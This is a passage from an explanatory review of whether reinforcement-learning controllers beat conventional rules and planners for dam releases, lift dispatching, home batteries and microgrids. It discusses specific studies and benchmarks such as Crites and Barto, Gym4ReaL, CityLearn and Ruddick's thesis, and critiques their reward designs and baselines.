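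Supporters of reinforcement learning can reply that EMODPS is itself a reinforcement learning method. Zanutto and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop it, classify it that way because it improves a policy by trial and error in a simulator. Osika and colleagues treat it as an outside method from water management. If Zanutto and colleagues are right, a learned policy has already performed best in the Nile comparison, and that comparison was between two kinds of learning. EMODPS searches directly for a compact formula and judges it by its results over decades, while the other approach trains neural networks from the rewards of single steps.

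Dam problems suit evolutionary search unusually well because they have few inputs, a formula with a few dozen parameters can express a good release rule, and the simulator is fast. As the number of inputs and parameters grows, evolutionary search has more combinations to try, while step-by-step learning can use the information in each day's reward. The Nile model, with four dams and five inputs, was too small for this to give step-by-step learning an advantage.

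## Can a learned dispatcher move lift passengers faster than conventional rules?

A group of lifts needs a new decision every few seconds, compared with one a day for a dam. The dispatcher is the computer that makes these decisions, mainly by choosing which car answers which call. Researchers have trained dispatchers in simulators since the mid-1990s, and most have outperformed the conventional rules in the same tests. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which rules the researchers chose and which passengers they counted.

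### Why dispatching is hard

A passenger makes a hall call by pressing the up or down button on a landing, and a car call by pressing a floor number inside the car. A hall call gives the dispatcher a floor and a direction, but not the passenger's destination or the number of people waiting.

Traffic also changes through the day. Wan, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, simulated an office in which most people ride up from the lobby between 7:00 and 10:00 and down to it between 16:00 and 19:00. Around lunch they do both, and the rest of the day they move between floors with no main direction. An idle car is most useful in the lobby in the morning and upstairs in the evening, so a good rule for one period can perform poorly in another.

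A building with several lifts has too many possible states for dynamic programming, which easily solves a single lake. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the number for ten floors and four cars. The 18 hall buttons can be on or off in 2^18 combinations, the 40 car buttons in 2^40, and the four cars have 18^4 combinations of position and direction. The product is about 3 × 10^22, which leaves out how long each passenger has waited. A computer that checked a billion of these states per second would need almost a million years for one pass. The case for a learned policy is therefore stronger here than it was for the dam.

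### How conventional dispatchers work

Passengers expect a lift not to pass a floor where somebody inside wants to get out, and not to turn round while somebody inside still wants to go further in the same direction. Almost every dispatcher obeys both rules.

*Application of Deep Q Learning with Simulation Results for Elevator Optimization* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) implements a version of the simplest method, collective control. An empty car goes to the nearest floor with a hall call and picks a direction in which someone there wants to travel. It keeps moving that way, letting people out and picking up anyone going the same way, until it is empty. In a down-collective system, cars stop for hall calls only on the way down, which suits a building where nearly everyone upstairs is leaving.

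Sectoring divides the building into zones and assigns each lift to one. This keeps the lifts spread out, but fixed zones work badly if some floors are much busier than others. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, tried six equal zones for six lifts, and this did worse than choosing a lift at random. They note that modern systems move the zones with the traffic and can put several lifts in one zone.

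A third approach estimates times. When a new hall call comes in, the dispatcher computes a cost for each car e and sends the cheapest:

cost(e) = time for car e to take the new passenger to the destination + delay to everyone car e is already serving

The estimated time to destination (ETD) method assigns a call to the car with the lowest total of the new passenger's time to destination and the delays to the car's current passengers. Suppose car A could deliver the new passenger in 40 seconds but would delay each of its five current passengers by 8 seconds, for a total of 40 + 5 × 8 = 80 seconds. Car B is empty but further away and needs 60 seconds, so it gets the call, although A would be quicker for the new passenger. According to Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, many ThyssenKrupp lifts still use ETD. The simpler estimated time of arrival (ETA) method considers how soon each car can reach the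 caller.

Some dispatchers search through many possible assignments and pick the one with the best score, which can include electricity use as well as time. *Reducing Energy Consumption by an Optimization Algorithm in Elevator Group Control*, an article in the trade magazine *Elevator World*, suggests adjusting the weights on electricity and time as traffic changes, so that the lifts save energy in quiet periods and maintain service in busy ones.

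### Crites and Barto's ten-storey building

Crites and Barto trained their dispatcher on a simulated afternoon rush hour. Passengers arrived at random on floors 2 to 10, at average rates that changed every five minutes, and rode to the lobby. In the simulator, a car took 1.45 seconds to pass a floor at full speed and 7.19 seconds to brake, open and close its doors and speed up again. Each passenger took about a second to get in or out, and a car held 20.

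Crites and Barto could not use Q-learning with a table, so they used neural networks to estimate the values. (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet wrongly describe this work as using a table.) Each of the four cars had its own learning program, which decided whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it. Its network had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs, one for each choice. The inputs encoded which down buttons people had pressed and how long ago, the car's own position, and the rough positions of the other cars. Crites and Barto also built in some common-sense rules. For example, a car could not stop where nobody wanted to get on or off, or pick people up where another car had already stopped.

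All four programs received the same penalty, the sum of the squared waiting times. Squaring makes one wait of 60 seconds count as much as nine waits of 20 seconds, so a dispatcher is penalised heavily for leaving a few people waiting a long time. Real lifts cannot measure every wait, because only the first person in a queue presses the button. Crites and Barto therefore estimated how many others had probably arrived since. Training with these estimates worked slightly better than training with the true waits from the simulator. They attributed this to the algorithm learning averages in either case.

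Training took 60,000 simulated hours, or four days on a workstation of the time. The test then covered 30 simulated hours.

| Dispatcher | Average wait | Average wait plus ride | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoring | 21.4 s | 47.7 s | 1.12% |
| Longest-waiting passenger first | 19.1 s | 46.6 s | 0.89% |
| Highest waiting floor first | 16.8 s | 48.6 s | 0.16% |
| FIM, a search that minimises a load measure | 16.0 s | 47.9 s | 0.11% |
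| ESA, a search for the fastest way to empty the building | 15.1 s | 47.1 s | 0.25% |
| Learned, one network per car | 14.7 s | 41.7 s | 0.07% |

The learned dispatcher cut the average wait by 31 percent compared with sectoring, which Crites and Barto say resembled what many real lifts used. Compared with ESA, it cut the wait by 0.4 seconds, or 3 percent. Quoting only the first figure overstates what learning added, because a simple rule, highest floor first, already achieved most of the improvement over sectoring.

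The stronger result is in total time. Subtracting the wait from the total gives a ride of 27 seconds with the learned dispatcher and 32 seconds with ESA. The learned dispatcher matched the best search on waits and roughly matched the simple rules on rides, although its penalty did not include ride time.

The simulator also gave ESA the exact length of every queue, which no real dispatcher knows. With estimated queue lengths, its average wait rose to 15.8 seconds. But ESA and FIM needed so much computation that Crites and Barto thought both would be hard to run in real time. That was a good argument for a small network in the 1990s but is a weaker one now. Wan and colleagues timed a genetic algorithm, one of the slowest search methods in use, at 0.4 seconds per decision. Few passengers would notice the difference between that and the 0.0006 seconds their learned dispatcher took.

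Crites and Barto then added passengers travelling up from the lobby, which the training had not included. The learned dispatcher still had the shortest average wait, 16.9 seconds against 17.9 for FIM, but 1.4 percent of its passengers waited more than a minute, against 0.5 percent under FIM. When they doubled the upward traffic, the learned dispatcher did best on both measures. *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998) also reports results from simulation only.

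### The single lift in Gym4ReaL

ElevatorEnv, the lift task in Gym4ReaL, is a simplified version of this problem. One car that holds four people serves a ground floor and four floors above it. Each episode simulates one hour of down-peak traffic, with every passenger going to the ground floor. Every second, the policy moves the car up, moves it down, or keeps it still with the doors open. The car moves at a constant 3 metres per second, and boarding takes no time.

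Floors are 6 metres apart, so the car takes two seconds per floor and can be at nine different heights, counting the points halfway between floors. It can hold 0 to 4 people. Each of the four upper floors has a queue of 0 to 3 people and 0 to 2 new arrivals. The number of states is therefore

9 × 5 × 4⁴ × 3⁴ = 933,120

With three actions, the Q-learning table has 2.8 million entries. A full run of 100,000 episodes makes 360 million updates, an average of about 130 per entry, although common situations get far more than rare ones.

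The reward each second is minus the number of people in the queues and the car. When the car empties at the ground floor, the reward also includes a bonus of β per passenger delivered. Salaorni and colleagues added the bonus to speed up learning, but their parameter lists for the task omit the value of β.

The simplifications are deliberate. Gym4ReaL's *ElevatorEnv*, the documentation page for the task, calls it the "less" realistic environment of the suite and says it exists for table-based algorithms, including those with mathematical guarantees. But the task is also small enough that dynamic programming could compute the best possible policy for any set of arrival rates. That would have shown how close Q-learning came to the optimum, which is impossible to know for a building like Crites and Barto's.

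Salaorni and colleagues instead compared Q-learning and the related algorithm SARSA, each trained with one seed, against three simple policies: acting at random, going to the floor with the most people waiting (longest-first), and going to the floor with the fewest (shortest-first). Both learned policies beat all three over 30 test episodes, and Q-learning did better than SARSA.

Longest-first and shortest-first are seriously handicapped because the car takes passengers from one floor straight to the ground floor, even if it has room and passes people who are waiting. Ordinary down-collective control would stop for them. If one person is waiting on each of the four floors and each door opening takes one second, four direct trips take 18 + 14 + 10 + 6 = 48 seconds. A down-collective car goes to the top, stops at every floor on the way down and finishes in 21 seconds.

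The queue limit makes this worse. A queue holds at most three people and the car holds four, so a car that visits only one floor per trip almost never fills up. Q-learning can learn to stop on the way down, and it probably did. Its lead over rules that cannot do this shows little about whether it would beat the control logic of an ordinary lift. Crites and Barto had already tested a rule that starts from the highest waiting floor, and adding one to ElevatorEnv would take only a few lines of code.

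### Passengers who drop out of the count

When a queue in ElevatorEnv already has three people, anyone else who arrives takes the stairs and adds nothing to the policy's penalty. A lift that never moves is therefore penalised at most 4 × 3 = 12 points per second, or 43,200 for the hour, however many people it fails to serve.

At the highest arrival rate, one person every ten seconds on each floor, 1,440 people want the lift during the hour. If they all stayed in the queue, a lift that never moved would receive a penalty of about 2.6 million, 60 times as much.

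The cap matters at the highest arrival rates because queues must fill up. A round trip to floor f takes 4f seconds of travel. Even with a full car of four, that is f seconds per passenger, or 2.5 seconds on average over the four floors. At 0.4 arrivals per second, the lift would have to travel the whole time, leaving no time to open its doors, so no policy can carry everyone. Salaorni and colleagues say they chose the range of rates to avoid overloading the lift, but the top of the range does overload it.

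Once queues are full, the reward also favours the wrong floors. Suppose the lift empties a full queue of three people and does not return for several minutes. On a floor where someone arrives every 10 seconds, the three places fill again after about 10, 20 and 30 seconds, so the visit saves 60 points of queue penalty. On a floor where someone arrives every 100 seconds, they fill after about 100, 200 and 300 seconds, so the visit saves 600. Both visits serve three people, but the saving is ten times as large on the quiet floor, while new arrivals on the busy floor are soon turned away again. Without the cap on queue length, the two visits would save the same amount. The bonus β is equal on both floors, so it reduces the distortion by an amount that depends on its value.

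Salaorni and colleagues report that the learned policies considerably reduced the total waiting time, which covers only people who got into a queue. They published returns but not the number of passengers delivered or turned away, so a reader cannot check how many people used the stairs under each policy.

Other simulators avoid the problem by penalising lost passengers. *Environment*, the documentation of a different simulated lift task, describes a reward with one penalty for each person who finds the queue full and another for each person who gives up waiting. By default, these two penalties have the largest weights of the negative terms. A similar penalty in ElevatorEnv would have to exceed the penalty the passenger would have added by waiting, or turning people away would still improve the score.

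Cao and colleagues found the same effect when they trained deep Q-learning to operate a single lift in an eight-storey building with about 200 workers. They hoped to match their hand-coded collective rule but failed. Over ten simulated days, the lift delivered 13, 31, 12, 9, 5, 7, 10, 2, 27 and 0 people per day. The fifth day had the best average journey time, 26 minutes, but the lift delivered only five people that day. The average counts only delivered passengers, so it can improve when the lift leaves the difficult ones behind.

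Cao and colleagues blame the failure on random hall calls. They argue that because new calls appear regardless of what the lift does, the problem is not a Markov decision process and Q-learning is not guaranteed to succeed. This is wrong because the probabilities in a Markov decision process can cover events the controller does not influence, such as a person pressing a button. Crites and Barto's networks learned well even though their passengers also arrived at random.

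A more likely cause is too little training, since ten days is very short compared with 60,000 hours. Another is a possible sign error. The published pseudocode subtracts the estimated value of the next state from the reward, whereas Q-learning adds it. If the program did the same, the network was learning the wrong target and more training would not have helped.

### A whole working day in a larger building

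Wan and colleagues aimed to train a single policy for the whole day in a building with 20 floors, four cars and 1,200 people. Earlier studies usually trained one policy per traffic pattern, so a real building would need another program to recognise the pattern and switch policies.

Their method refines DQN. Experiences from the morning and the evening can push the network's weights in opposite directions, so they divided the day into ten periods and computed a separate update for each. Where two updates conflicted, they removed the conflicting part. They also gave the network the arrival rates for each floor.

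| Average wait in seconds | Look (a collective rule) | ETA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning up-peak | 170.5 | 95.4 | 61.7 |
| Between floors | 30.3 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Lunch | 136.5 | 98.0 | 67.2 |
| Evening down-peak | 30.5 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Whole day | 104.7 | 66.6 | 47.6 |

The learned policy cut the average wait by about 2 seconds compared with ETA, or 8 to 9 percent, in the evening and for traffic between floors. In the morning and at lunch it cut the wait by more than 30 seconds, or about a third. The average wait under ETA in those two periods was a minute and a half, which suggests the lifts were close to capacity. Queues grow quickly near capacity, so a dispatcher that carries slightly more people per trip shortens them a great deal. A building with more lifts for its population would probably see savings closer to 2 seconds.

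Part of the gain also comes from giving the network passenger arrival rates. In most of the experiments, including those in the table, these were exactly the rates from which the simulator generated passengers. A real dispatcher would have to estimate them from past traffic, and the ETA rule did not use them. Without the arrival rates, the learned policy averaged 52.2 seconds over the whole day. It still beat ETA by 22 percent, so learning accounts for most of the improvement but not all of it.

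The study also tested how the reward affects fairness by training three policies on the evening rush. The penalty for each waiting passenger was constant in the first policy, grew in proportion to the wait in the second, and grew with the square of the wait in the third. The average wait hardly differed, at 22.0, 22.0 and 22.3 seconds respectively, but the longest wait fell from 248 seconds with the constant penalty to 222 with the proportional one and 203 with the squared one.

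### The six lifts at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet modelled an existing building with 15 floors and six lifts. They recorded button presses there in June 2023 and used them to reconstruct when people arrived and where they went. The recordings do not show how many people each press represented, so the researchers drew group sizes at random from a distribution fitted to other buildings.

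Their simulator advances in 0.1-second intervals, which they call infra-steps. The policy makes a decision only when somebody registers a new hall call, on average every 328 infra-steps, or about 33 seconds. Decisions are far less frequent than in Wan and colleagues' design, which can require one each time a car reaches a floor.

At each decision, the policy sends one, two or three of the six lifts to the call, which gives 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 options. Each chosen lift adds the floor to its list and works through the list by the usual passenger rules. Reassigning every open call at each decision would give 6^m combinations for m calls, or 1.7 million for eight calls. With the simpler scheme, however, the dispatcher cannot revise an earlier choice when a later call makes it look poor.

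The reward is a running penalty with a few extras:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each passenger waiting or riding, per 0.1 s | −0.01 |
| Each moving lift, per 0.1 s | −0.01 |
| Passenger boards | +2 |
| Passenger arrives | +2 |
| Lift stops for a call but is full | −10 |

The reward function penalises a moving lift as much as one waiting passenger. The two bonuses give the policy feedback soon after a good decision. They add up to the same total for every policy that serves everybody, so they create no incentive to serve fewer people.

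The irregular gaps between decisions complicate discounting. Crites and Barto and Wan and colleagues discounted by elapsed time, so a reward counts for less the more seconds pass before it. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet compared this with a fixed factor of 0.95 per decision, however long the gap, and the fixed factor worked better. Discounting by time made learning unstable because it reduced the value of the next state almost to zero at night, when tens of thousands of infra-steps can pass between two calls, but barely reduced it at busy moments. Their worked example gives a factor of 0.99999 per infra-step as equivalent to an average of 0.95 per decision, but it comes to 0.997, and the correct factor is about 0.99984. If the experiment used 0.99999, the two versions also differed in how far ahead they looked.

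The baseline was the ETD method, the strongest of the six rules tested. After 10 million training steps, the learned policy beat it by about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10 percent, but used more energy. The paper refers to both waiting time and travel time, so it is not clear whether the 2 seconds include the ride.

The learned policy had two advantages in the comparison. Its inputs included the ETD score of every lift, so it only had to improve on the baseline's own calculation. It could also send several lifts to one call, while ETD always sends one. To test the second advantage, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet trained a version that could send only one lift. It did slightly better than ETD overall, with similar waiting times and energy use, so most of the time saved by the full policy came from sending a second lift. An ETD rule that also sent a second lift when the building was quiet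 might have saved much of the same time, but the study did not include one.

The learned policy sent fewer lifts per call around lunch, the busiest time. When Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet increased the group sizes by half and then doubled them without retraining, it sent even fewer and kept its lead over ETD.

Nobody has yet connected this dispatcher to the university's lifts, and the other learned dispatchers described here also ran only in simulation. A poor dispatcher would mainly waste people's time, since a lift's brakes and door locks work independently of it. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet say theirs would still need separate rules for fires and out-of-service lifts, which the simulator does not include.

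## Can a learned controller run a battery or microgrid more cheaply than rules or forecasts?

A microgrid produces some of its own electricity, usually stores part of it in a battery, and trades the rest with the main grid. It can be a single house with solar panels, a rural town or a data centre. Some microgrids can also disconnect from the main grid and supply themselves, called island mode.

Batteries are a harder test for a learned controller than lifts because the rival methods are stronger. Given future prices and demand, a standard optimisation program can usually find the cheapest schedule, or one close to it. Some of that information is public, since European wholesale markets set prices a day ahead. The outcome of a comparison therefore depends largely on how much information about the future each controller has.

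### What the controller decides each hour

Suppose a household sells electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys it at 22 cents. At noon its solar panels produce 2 kWh more than the house uses. Selling the surplus earns 10 cents. If the household stores the surplus instead and the battery loses a tenth of it, the household buys 1.8 kWh less in the evening and saves about 40 cents, 30 cents more than it would earn by selling.

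This leads to the "battery first" rule, which stores every surplus and uses the battery before buying anything. The rule does badly when evening prices vary, because it uses the stored energy in the first hour of shortage rather than the most expensive one. It also ignores that each cycle wears the battery slightly, and when electricity prices are low, this wear can cost more than the household saves.

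### How MicrogridEnv models a home

MicrogridEnv, the battery task in Gym4ReaL, simulates a house in Italy with 3 kW of solar panels and a lithium-ion battery. Each hour the policy receives the battery's charge level and temperature, the current buying and selling prices, and the time of day and year. It also receives the previous hour's demand and solar output, because the coming hour's values aren't known in advance.

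The policy answers with a single number a between 0 and 1, which splits the difference between production and consumption:

net power = solar output − demand

battery power = a × net power

grid power = (1 − a) × net power

If a = 0.75 and the house has a 2 kW surplus, the battery takes 1.5 kW and the house sells 0.5 kW. If the house is 2 kW short, the battery delivers 1.5 kW and the house buys 0.5 kW.

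The same value of a therefore has different effects depending on the sign of the net power, which the policy has to predict. If the house was short of power at 8 o'clock, the policy may set a = 0 to save the battery for later. If the sun then comes out, a = 0 sells the whole surplus.

The battery can't go above a full charge or below 20 percent. With σ as the charge level, C as the capacity and V as the voltage, the limits for a one-hour step are:

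(0.2 − σ) × C × V ≤ battery power ≤ (1 − σ) × C × V

With a capacity of 60 ampere-hours and a typical 350 volts, the battery holds 21 kWh (C × V). At 90 percent charge it can accept 2.1 kW for an hour, and at 25 percent it can deliver 1.05 kW for an hour. The simulator cuts back any larger request and deducts a penalty proportional to the excess.

The rest of the reward, in euros, is the income from electricity sold minus the costs of electricity bought and battery ageing. The buying price is always higher than the selling price because it includes taxes and the supplier's fees.

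### What battery wear costs

A battery's health is its present capacity as a share of its original capacity. The simulator lowers it a little every hour, both for use and for the passage of time, and converts the loss into money:

ageing cost = replacement cost × health lost / (1 − health at end of life)

Salaorni and colleagues set the battery's replacement cost at 3,000 euros. They say a battery typically reaches the end of its life at 60 to 80 percent of its original capacity, but their parameter list omits the value they used. At 80 percent, the battery can lose 20 percentage points of capacity before replacement, so each point costs 3,000 × 0.01 / 0.20 = 150 euros. At 60 percent, each point costs 75 euros, so the missing value can change the cost of battery wear by a factor of two.

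The wear cost per kilowatt-hour depends on how many cycles the battery lasts. If it loses its 20 points over 3,000 full cycles of 16.8 kWh, it delivers about 50,000 kWh, and the wear costs about 6 cents per kWh. In the noon example, the wear on 1.8 kWh would then be 11 cents, and the advantage of storing would shrink from 30 cents to 19. If electricity cost a tenth as much, storing would lose 8 cents.

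A battery also ages when idle, so a rule that never uses it still incurs some ageing cost in the simulator. A household without a battery would have no such cost, but none of the baselines represents that household. The benchmark can therefore show how to use a battery but not whether to buy one.

### No cheap power at night

In MicrogridEnv, the house can't buy cheap electricity and store it, because the battery can't charge while the house imports power. The environment splits the house's net power between the battery and the grid, so both shares always have the same sign. The battery charges while the house sells a surplus, and discharges while the house buys to cover a shortfall. The house can't sell stored energy to the grid either.

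Suppose electricity costs 8 cents per kWh at night and 25 cents in the evening. Buying 5 kWh at night costs 40 cents and, after losses of a tenth, replaces evening purchases worth 1.13 euros. After 27 cents of battery wear, the household gains about 45 cents. Many real batteries earn money mainly this way. In MicrogridEnv, if the house is using 0.3 kW at 3 a.m., the policy can only decide where that 0.3 kW comes from, so it cannot buy extra electricity to store for the evening.

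The restriction matters more because the battery is large for the house. In northern Italy, 3 kW of panels produce roughly 10 kWh on an average day, and the house uses part of that directly. The battery can store 16.8 kWh, so much of its capacity goes unused, especially in winter.

Other simulators allow the trade. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate a data-centre microgrid with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a grid connection. The controller acts every five minutes and also schedules computing jobs and cooling. Pan and colleagues trained PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored experience like DQN but can choose continuous actions. On one test day, the SAC policy charged the battery from the grid during the first two hours, when power was cheap, and discharged it through a morning price peak above £100 per megawatt-hour. It recharged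 the battery around midday and discharged it again in the evening.

SAC had an average return of −2,595 and PPO −2,845, where higher is better. Both beat three rule-based baselines, the weakest of which uses as much renewable power as possible and scored −6,011. The return combines energy use, cost and carbon emissions, so it can't be converted into a saving in pounds. The simulator can also cut the grid connection, but the results don't score outages separately. The comparison didn't include an optimiser.

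### Results for 28 Italian households

Salaorni and colleagues trained PPO on 370 household demand profiles and tested it on 28 others, over a later year of prices and weather. PPO earned more on average than four rules: acting at random, using only the grid, using the battery first, and splitting everything evenly. Its results varied widely between households, which the researchers took as a sign that better algorithms are needed.

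*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a closely related study, used the same equations, replacement cost and number of households. Annual demand in the 28 test homes ranged from 1.5 to 5.05 MWh, so much of the variation reflects household size, which no algorithm can remove. In this study, the learned policy had the smallest spread of all the methods.

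None of the strategies made a profit. The panels produced more than the house used in only 39.6 percent of the hours, and buying power always costs more than selling it earns, so "earning more" means losing less. The best of the rules was to use only the grid, and the learned policy cost 6.7 percent less than that over the year. It cost 3.2 percent less than an earlier learned controller trained with constant prices and a constant temperature.

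From about June to September, the learned policy was level with or slightly behind the earlier learned controllers and the grid-only rule in cumulative cost, so its lead apparently appeared only in the last months of the year. Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues do not explain why. They report a statistical test, paired by household, with a p-value of 0.0052. But all 28 households had the same sunshine and prices, so the result probably holds for other homes in that year, but the test cannot show that it holds in other years.

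Neither paper states the test year. The 2025 microgrid study gives its data range as 2015 to 2020, with the first four years used for training and the last for testing. This suggests the test year was 2020, when the pandemic reduced electricity demand and prices in Italy. But that split covers only five of the six calendar years, so the test year could also have been 2019. The Gym4ReaL paper gives the range as 2015 to 2021, which makes 2021 possible too. If the test year was 2020, the pandemic affected the test mainly through prices, because the household profiles come from a separate dataset.

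The choice of year matters because the best strategy changes with the price level. Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues multiplied all prices by factors from 0.1 to 2 and retrained the policy each time. Using only the grid was best at low prices, and the battery-first rule was best at high prices. The learned policy roughly matched the better rule in each case, and did so again when they varied the replacement cost from 200 to 10,000 euros. Retraining is useful because nobody has to work out which rule suits which price. But they tested each policy at the price level it was trained on, so the experiment shows that retraining works but doesn't show whether a trained policy can cope with a sudden change.

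The policy also receives only the current hour's price, although a real controller could receive the prices the market has already published for the rest of the day. A planner would use them to decide whether to hold the battery's charge until 8 in the evening. The study includes no planner, so the 6.7 percent figure doesn't measure how much a better-informed controller would save.

### Perfect forecasts and useless ones

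In the doctoral thesis *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, Ruddick (2026) compared learned controllers with MPC on ANM6-Easy, a simulated power grid from the gym-anm benchmark. The grid has a solar plant, a wind farm, a 100 MWh storage unit and three groups of consumers. Every 15 minutes the controller decides how much solar and wind power to accept and whether to charge or discharge the storage. The score counts energy losses and violations of line and voltage limits, so lower is better.

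| Controller | Average score on ANM6-Easy |
|---|---|
| MPC with a perfect forecast | 14.4 |
| SAC, without its four worst runs | 16.2 |
| Decision trees | 19.2 |
| SAC, all runs | 35.6 |
| PPO | 120.9 |
| MPC with a constant forecast | 127.7 |
| Random actions | 12,875 |

The two MPC controllers differ only in their forecasts, and the one with the constant forecast scores almost nine times worse. That forecast extends current conditions over the coming hours. At 6 in the morning on this grid, the wind is strong and demand is very low, but two hours later the wind has dropped and commuters are plugging in their cars. A controller using the constant forecast at 6 therefore plans for too much wind power and too little demand.

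SAC easily beats the second MPC planner, which assumes a constant forecast and so can't use the daily pattern in ANM6-Easy. The benchmark repeats the same day over and over, so copying yesterday's values would give a perfect forecast. SAC and the decision trees can learn this pattern in training. The fair comparison on this grid is with the score of 14.4, which SAC missed by about 13 percent in its good runs.

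Four of SAC's runs also did badly, scoring above 100. The two averages are only compatible if there were at least 18 runs, so no more than about one run in five failed this badly. Ruddick leaves these runs out of the main comparison because the decision-tree method trains five times and keeps the best result, which SAC did not do. This correction is reasonable, and a user of SAC would also need to train several times and keep the best result.

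Ruddick's own method, TreeC, produces the decision trees. It evolves them in a simulator, much as EMODPS evolves release rules for dams, but optimises a single score. The final controller is a few readable rules. One, for example, accepts up to 31.7 MW of wind power when industrial demand exceeds 13 MW and up to 21.7 MW otherwise. Training took about four hours on 105 processor threads.

*AutoGrid AI* (Guo, Eckhert and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a look-ahead optimiser that knows the true demand, solar output and prices for a whole week, and with a simple rule that stores surpluses, uses the battery in shortages and ignores prices. At Rye, a Norwegian microgrid that supplies a farm and three homes, PPO cost more than both. It met 30.6 percent of demand with grid power, compared with 17.9 percent for the simple rule.

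Over one simulated month at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, PPO cost 23,156 Canadian dollars, against 23,829 for the look-ahead program and 24,024 for the rule. Since PPO cost less, the look-ahead program did not find the true perfect-foresight optimum. The program can take only one action per time step, so it cannot discharge the battery and buy power in the same hour. Guo and colleagues also stopped the solver after 40 minutes for each week. The program plans each week separately and gives no value to energy left in the battery at the end. As printed, its energy balance also counts electricity that the microgrid sells as supply for its own consumers, although this may be an error in the paper and not in the code.

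PPO's saving is also difficult to explain. The simulated tariff depends only on how much power the town buys each day, with a lower rate for the first 40 kWh. That discount is worth at most 1.50 dollars a day, or about 45 dollars a month. PPO met 88.69 percent of the demand from the grid and the look-ahead program 88.27 percent, yet PPO's bill was 673 dollars lower. PPO may have left some demand unmet. It ran in island mode 10 percent of the time, and the town's only local source is solar power. Guo and colleagues report that PPO met all demand at Rye but give no such figure for Lac-Mégantic. Income from selling surplus power could also contribute to the saving. The town's data are synthetic, derived from the Norwegian farm's data and local weather records.

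Information about the test period can also reach a learned controller. At Rye, demand was much higher in the test weeks than in the training year, so Guo and colleagues scaled the test data down to the training range to keep the comparison fair. But the scaling factor depends on the highest demand in the test weeks, which nobody would know in advance, and a real controller would have had to handle the higher demand.

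### Home batteries in CityLearn

CityLearn is a simulator of groups of buildings with batteries, solar panels, heat pumps and hot-water tanks. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) sets up 17 example problems with one or two houses in Austin, Texas. It trains SAC on 13 days of June 2018, tests it on the other 17 days, and compares it mainly with hand-tuned rules. None of the 17 examples uses MPC, although the simulator supports it.

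The possible savings in these examples are also small. Electricity in the simulated tariff costs 5.87 cents per kWh on weekday afternoons and 2.89 cents at night. Even a 4 kWh battery that charged fully at night and discharged fully in the afternoon, without losses, would save about 12 cents per weekday.

CityLearn can simulate power cuts from two statistics that utilities publish, the average number of interruptions per customer per year and their average length. It picks the days at random, then a starting hour and a duration. In a place with 1.5 interruptions a year, a 17-day test would contain 0.07 interruptions on average. A study of how a controller handles power cuts therefore needs many simulated years or an artificially high interruption rate.

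The CityLearn Challenge 2022 did include both learned controllers and planners. Entrants controlled the batteries of 17 houses. They had full data for the first five, could test their controllers on five more without seeing the data, and saw nothing of the last seven, which made up half of the score. For most of the houses, then, they could not look up the future. The table, from Ruddick's account of the competition, gives each result relative to the same houses without batteries, so 0.80 means 20 percent lower.

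| Place | Method | Electricity cost | Emissions | Grid measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MPC over several scenarios, with reinforcement learning | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
| 2 | Neural network trained by evolution | 0.748 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| 3 | MPC | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.827 |
| 4 | Rules with reinforcement learning | 0.737 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.834 |
| 6 | MPC | 0.718 | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.840 |
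| 7 | Decision trees | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.946 | 0.853 |

Among the top entries, only the first- and fourth-place controllers used reinforcement learning, and both combined it with another method. The sixth-place MPC controller, submitted by Ruddick and a colleague, did as well as the winner on electricity cost. The winner's lead came mainly from the grid measures, which reward smooth demand. The winner's planner considered several possible futures, which may explain the advantage, but the results do not show how much the learning part added.

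Another experiment by Ruddick separates the effect of the learning method from that of the information it receives. The task was to heat a simulated house with a heat pump and floor heating, which store heat much as a battery stores electricity. The MPC controllers had perfect forecasts. The tests covered two two-week periods, each under three electricity tariffs, for a total of six scenarios. On average, the MPC controllers cost 0.04 euros per square metre more to run than the cheapest controller in each scenario, a conventional controller cost 0.21 more, and reinforcement learning cost 0.27 more. For this 192-square-metre house, reinforcement learning's extra cost comes to about 51 euros over two weeks. The learned controllers also left the house outside the comfortable temperature range for longer.

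Perfect forecasts do not explain this gap, because the decision trees had no forecast and still came within 0.03 euros of the cheapest controller. One of the reinforcement learning controllers had the same inputs and actions as the trees but did worse in every scenario. The best tree did little more than hold the room at 21.2 °C, just above the lower limit for comfort. A neural network could easily represent that rule, so the difficulty was finding it by trial and error. The average for reinforcement learning covers several algorithms and settings, and the best of them did better than 0.27.

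Ruddick also simulated a representative set of Belgian homes controlled by rules, MPC or decision trees. The better controllers reduced bills, particularly in poorly insulated homes and homes with solar panels or electric cars. But on average, the savings did not justify the current cost and effort of installing such a controller. On real batteries, MPC and the trees did worse than in simulation.

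### Trading electricity with pumped storage

A pumped-storage plant works as a very large battery, pumping water uphill when electricity is cheap and releasing it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet, 2026) uses a simulated plant called HydroDam to study which information a learned trader needs.

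The upper reservoir holds 100,000 cubic metres of water 30 metres above the turbine, or about 8 MWh of energy. Each hour the controller pumps at full power, releases at full power or does nothing. Pumping is 80 percent efficient and generating 90 percent, so 72 percent of the energy comes back. After buying at 40 euros per MWh, the plant must sell above 56 euros to make money. The model includes no wear or natural inflow.

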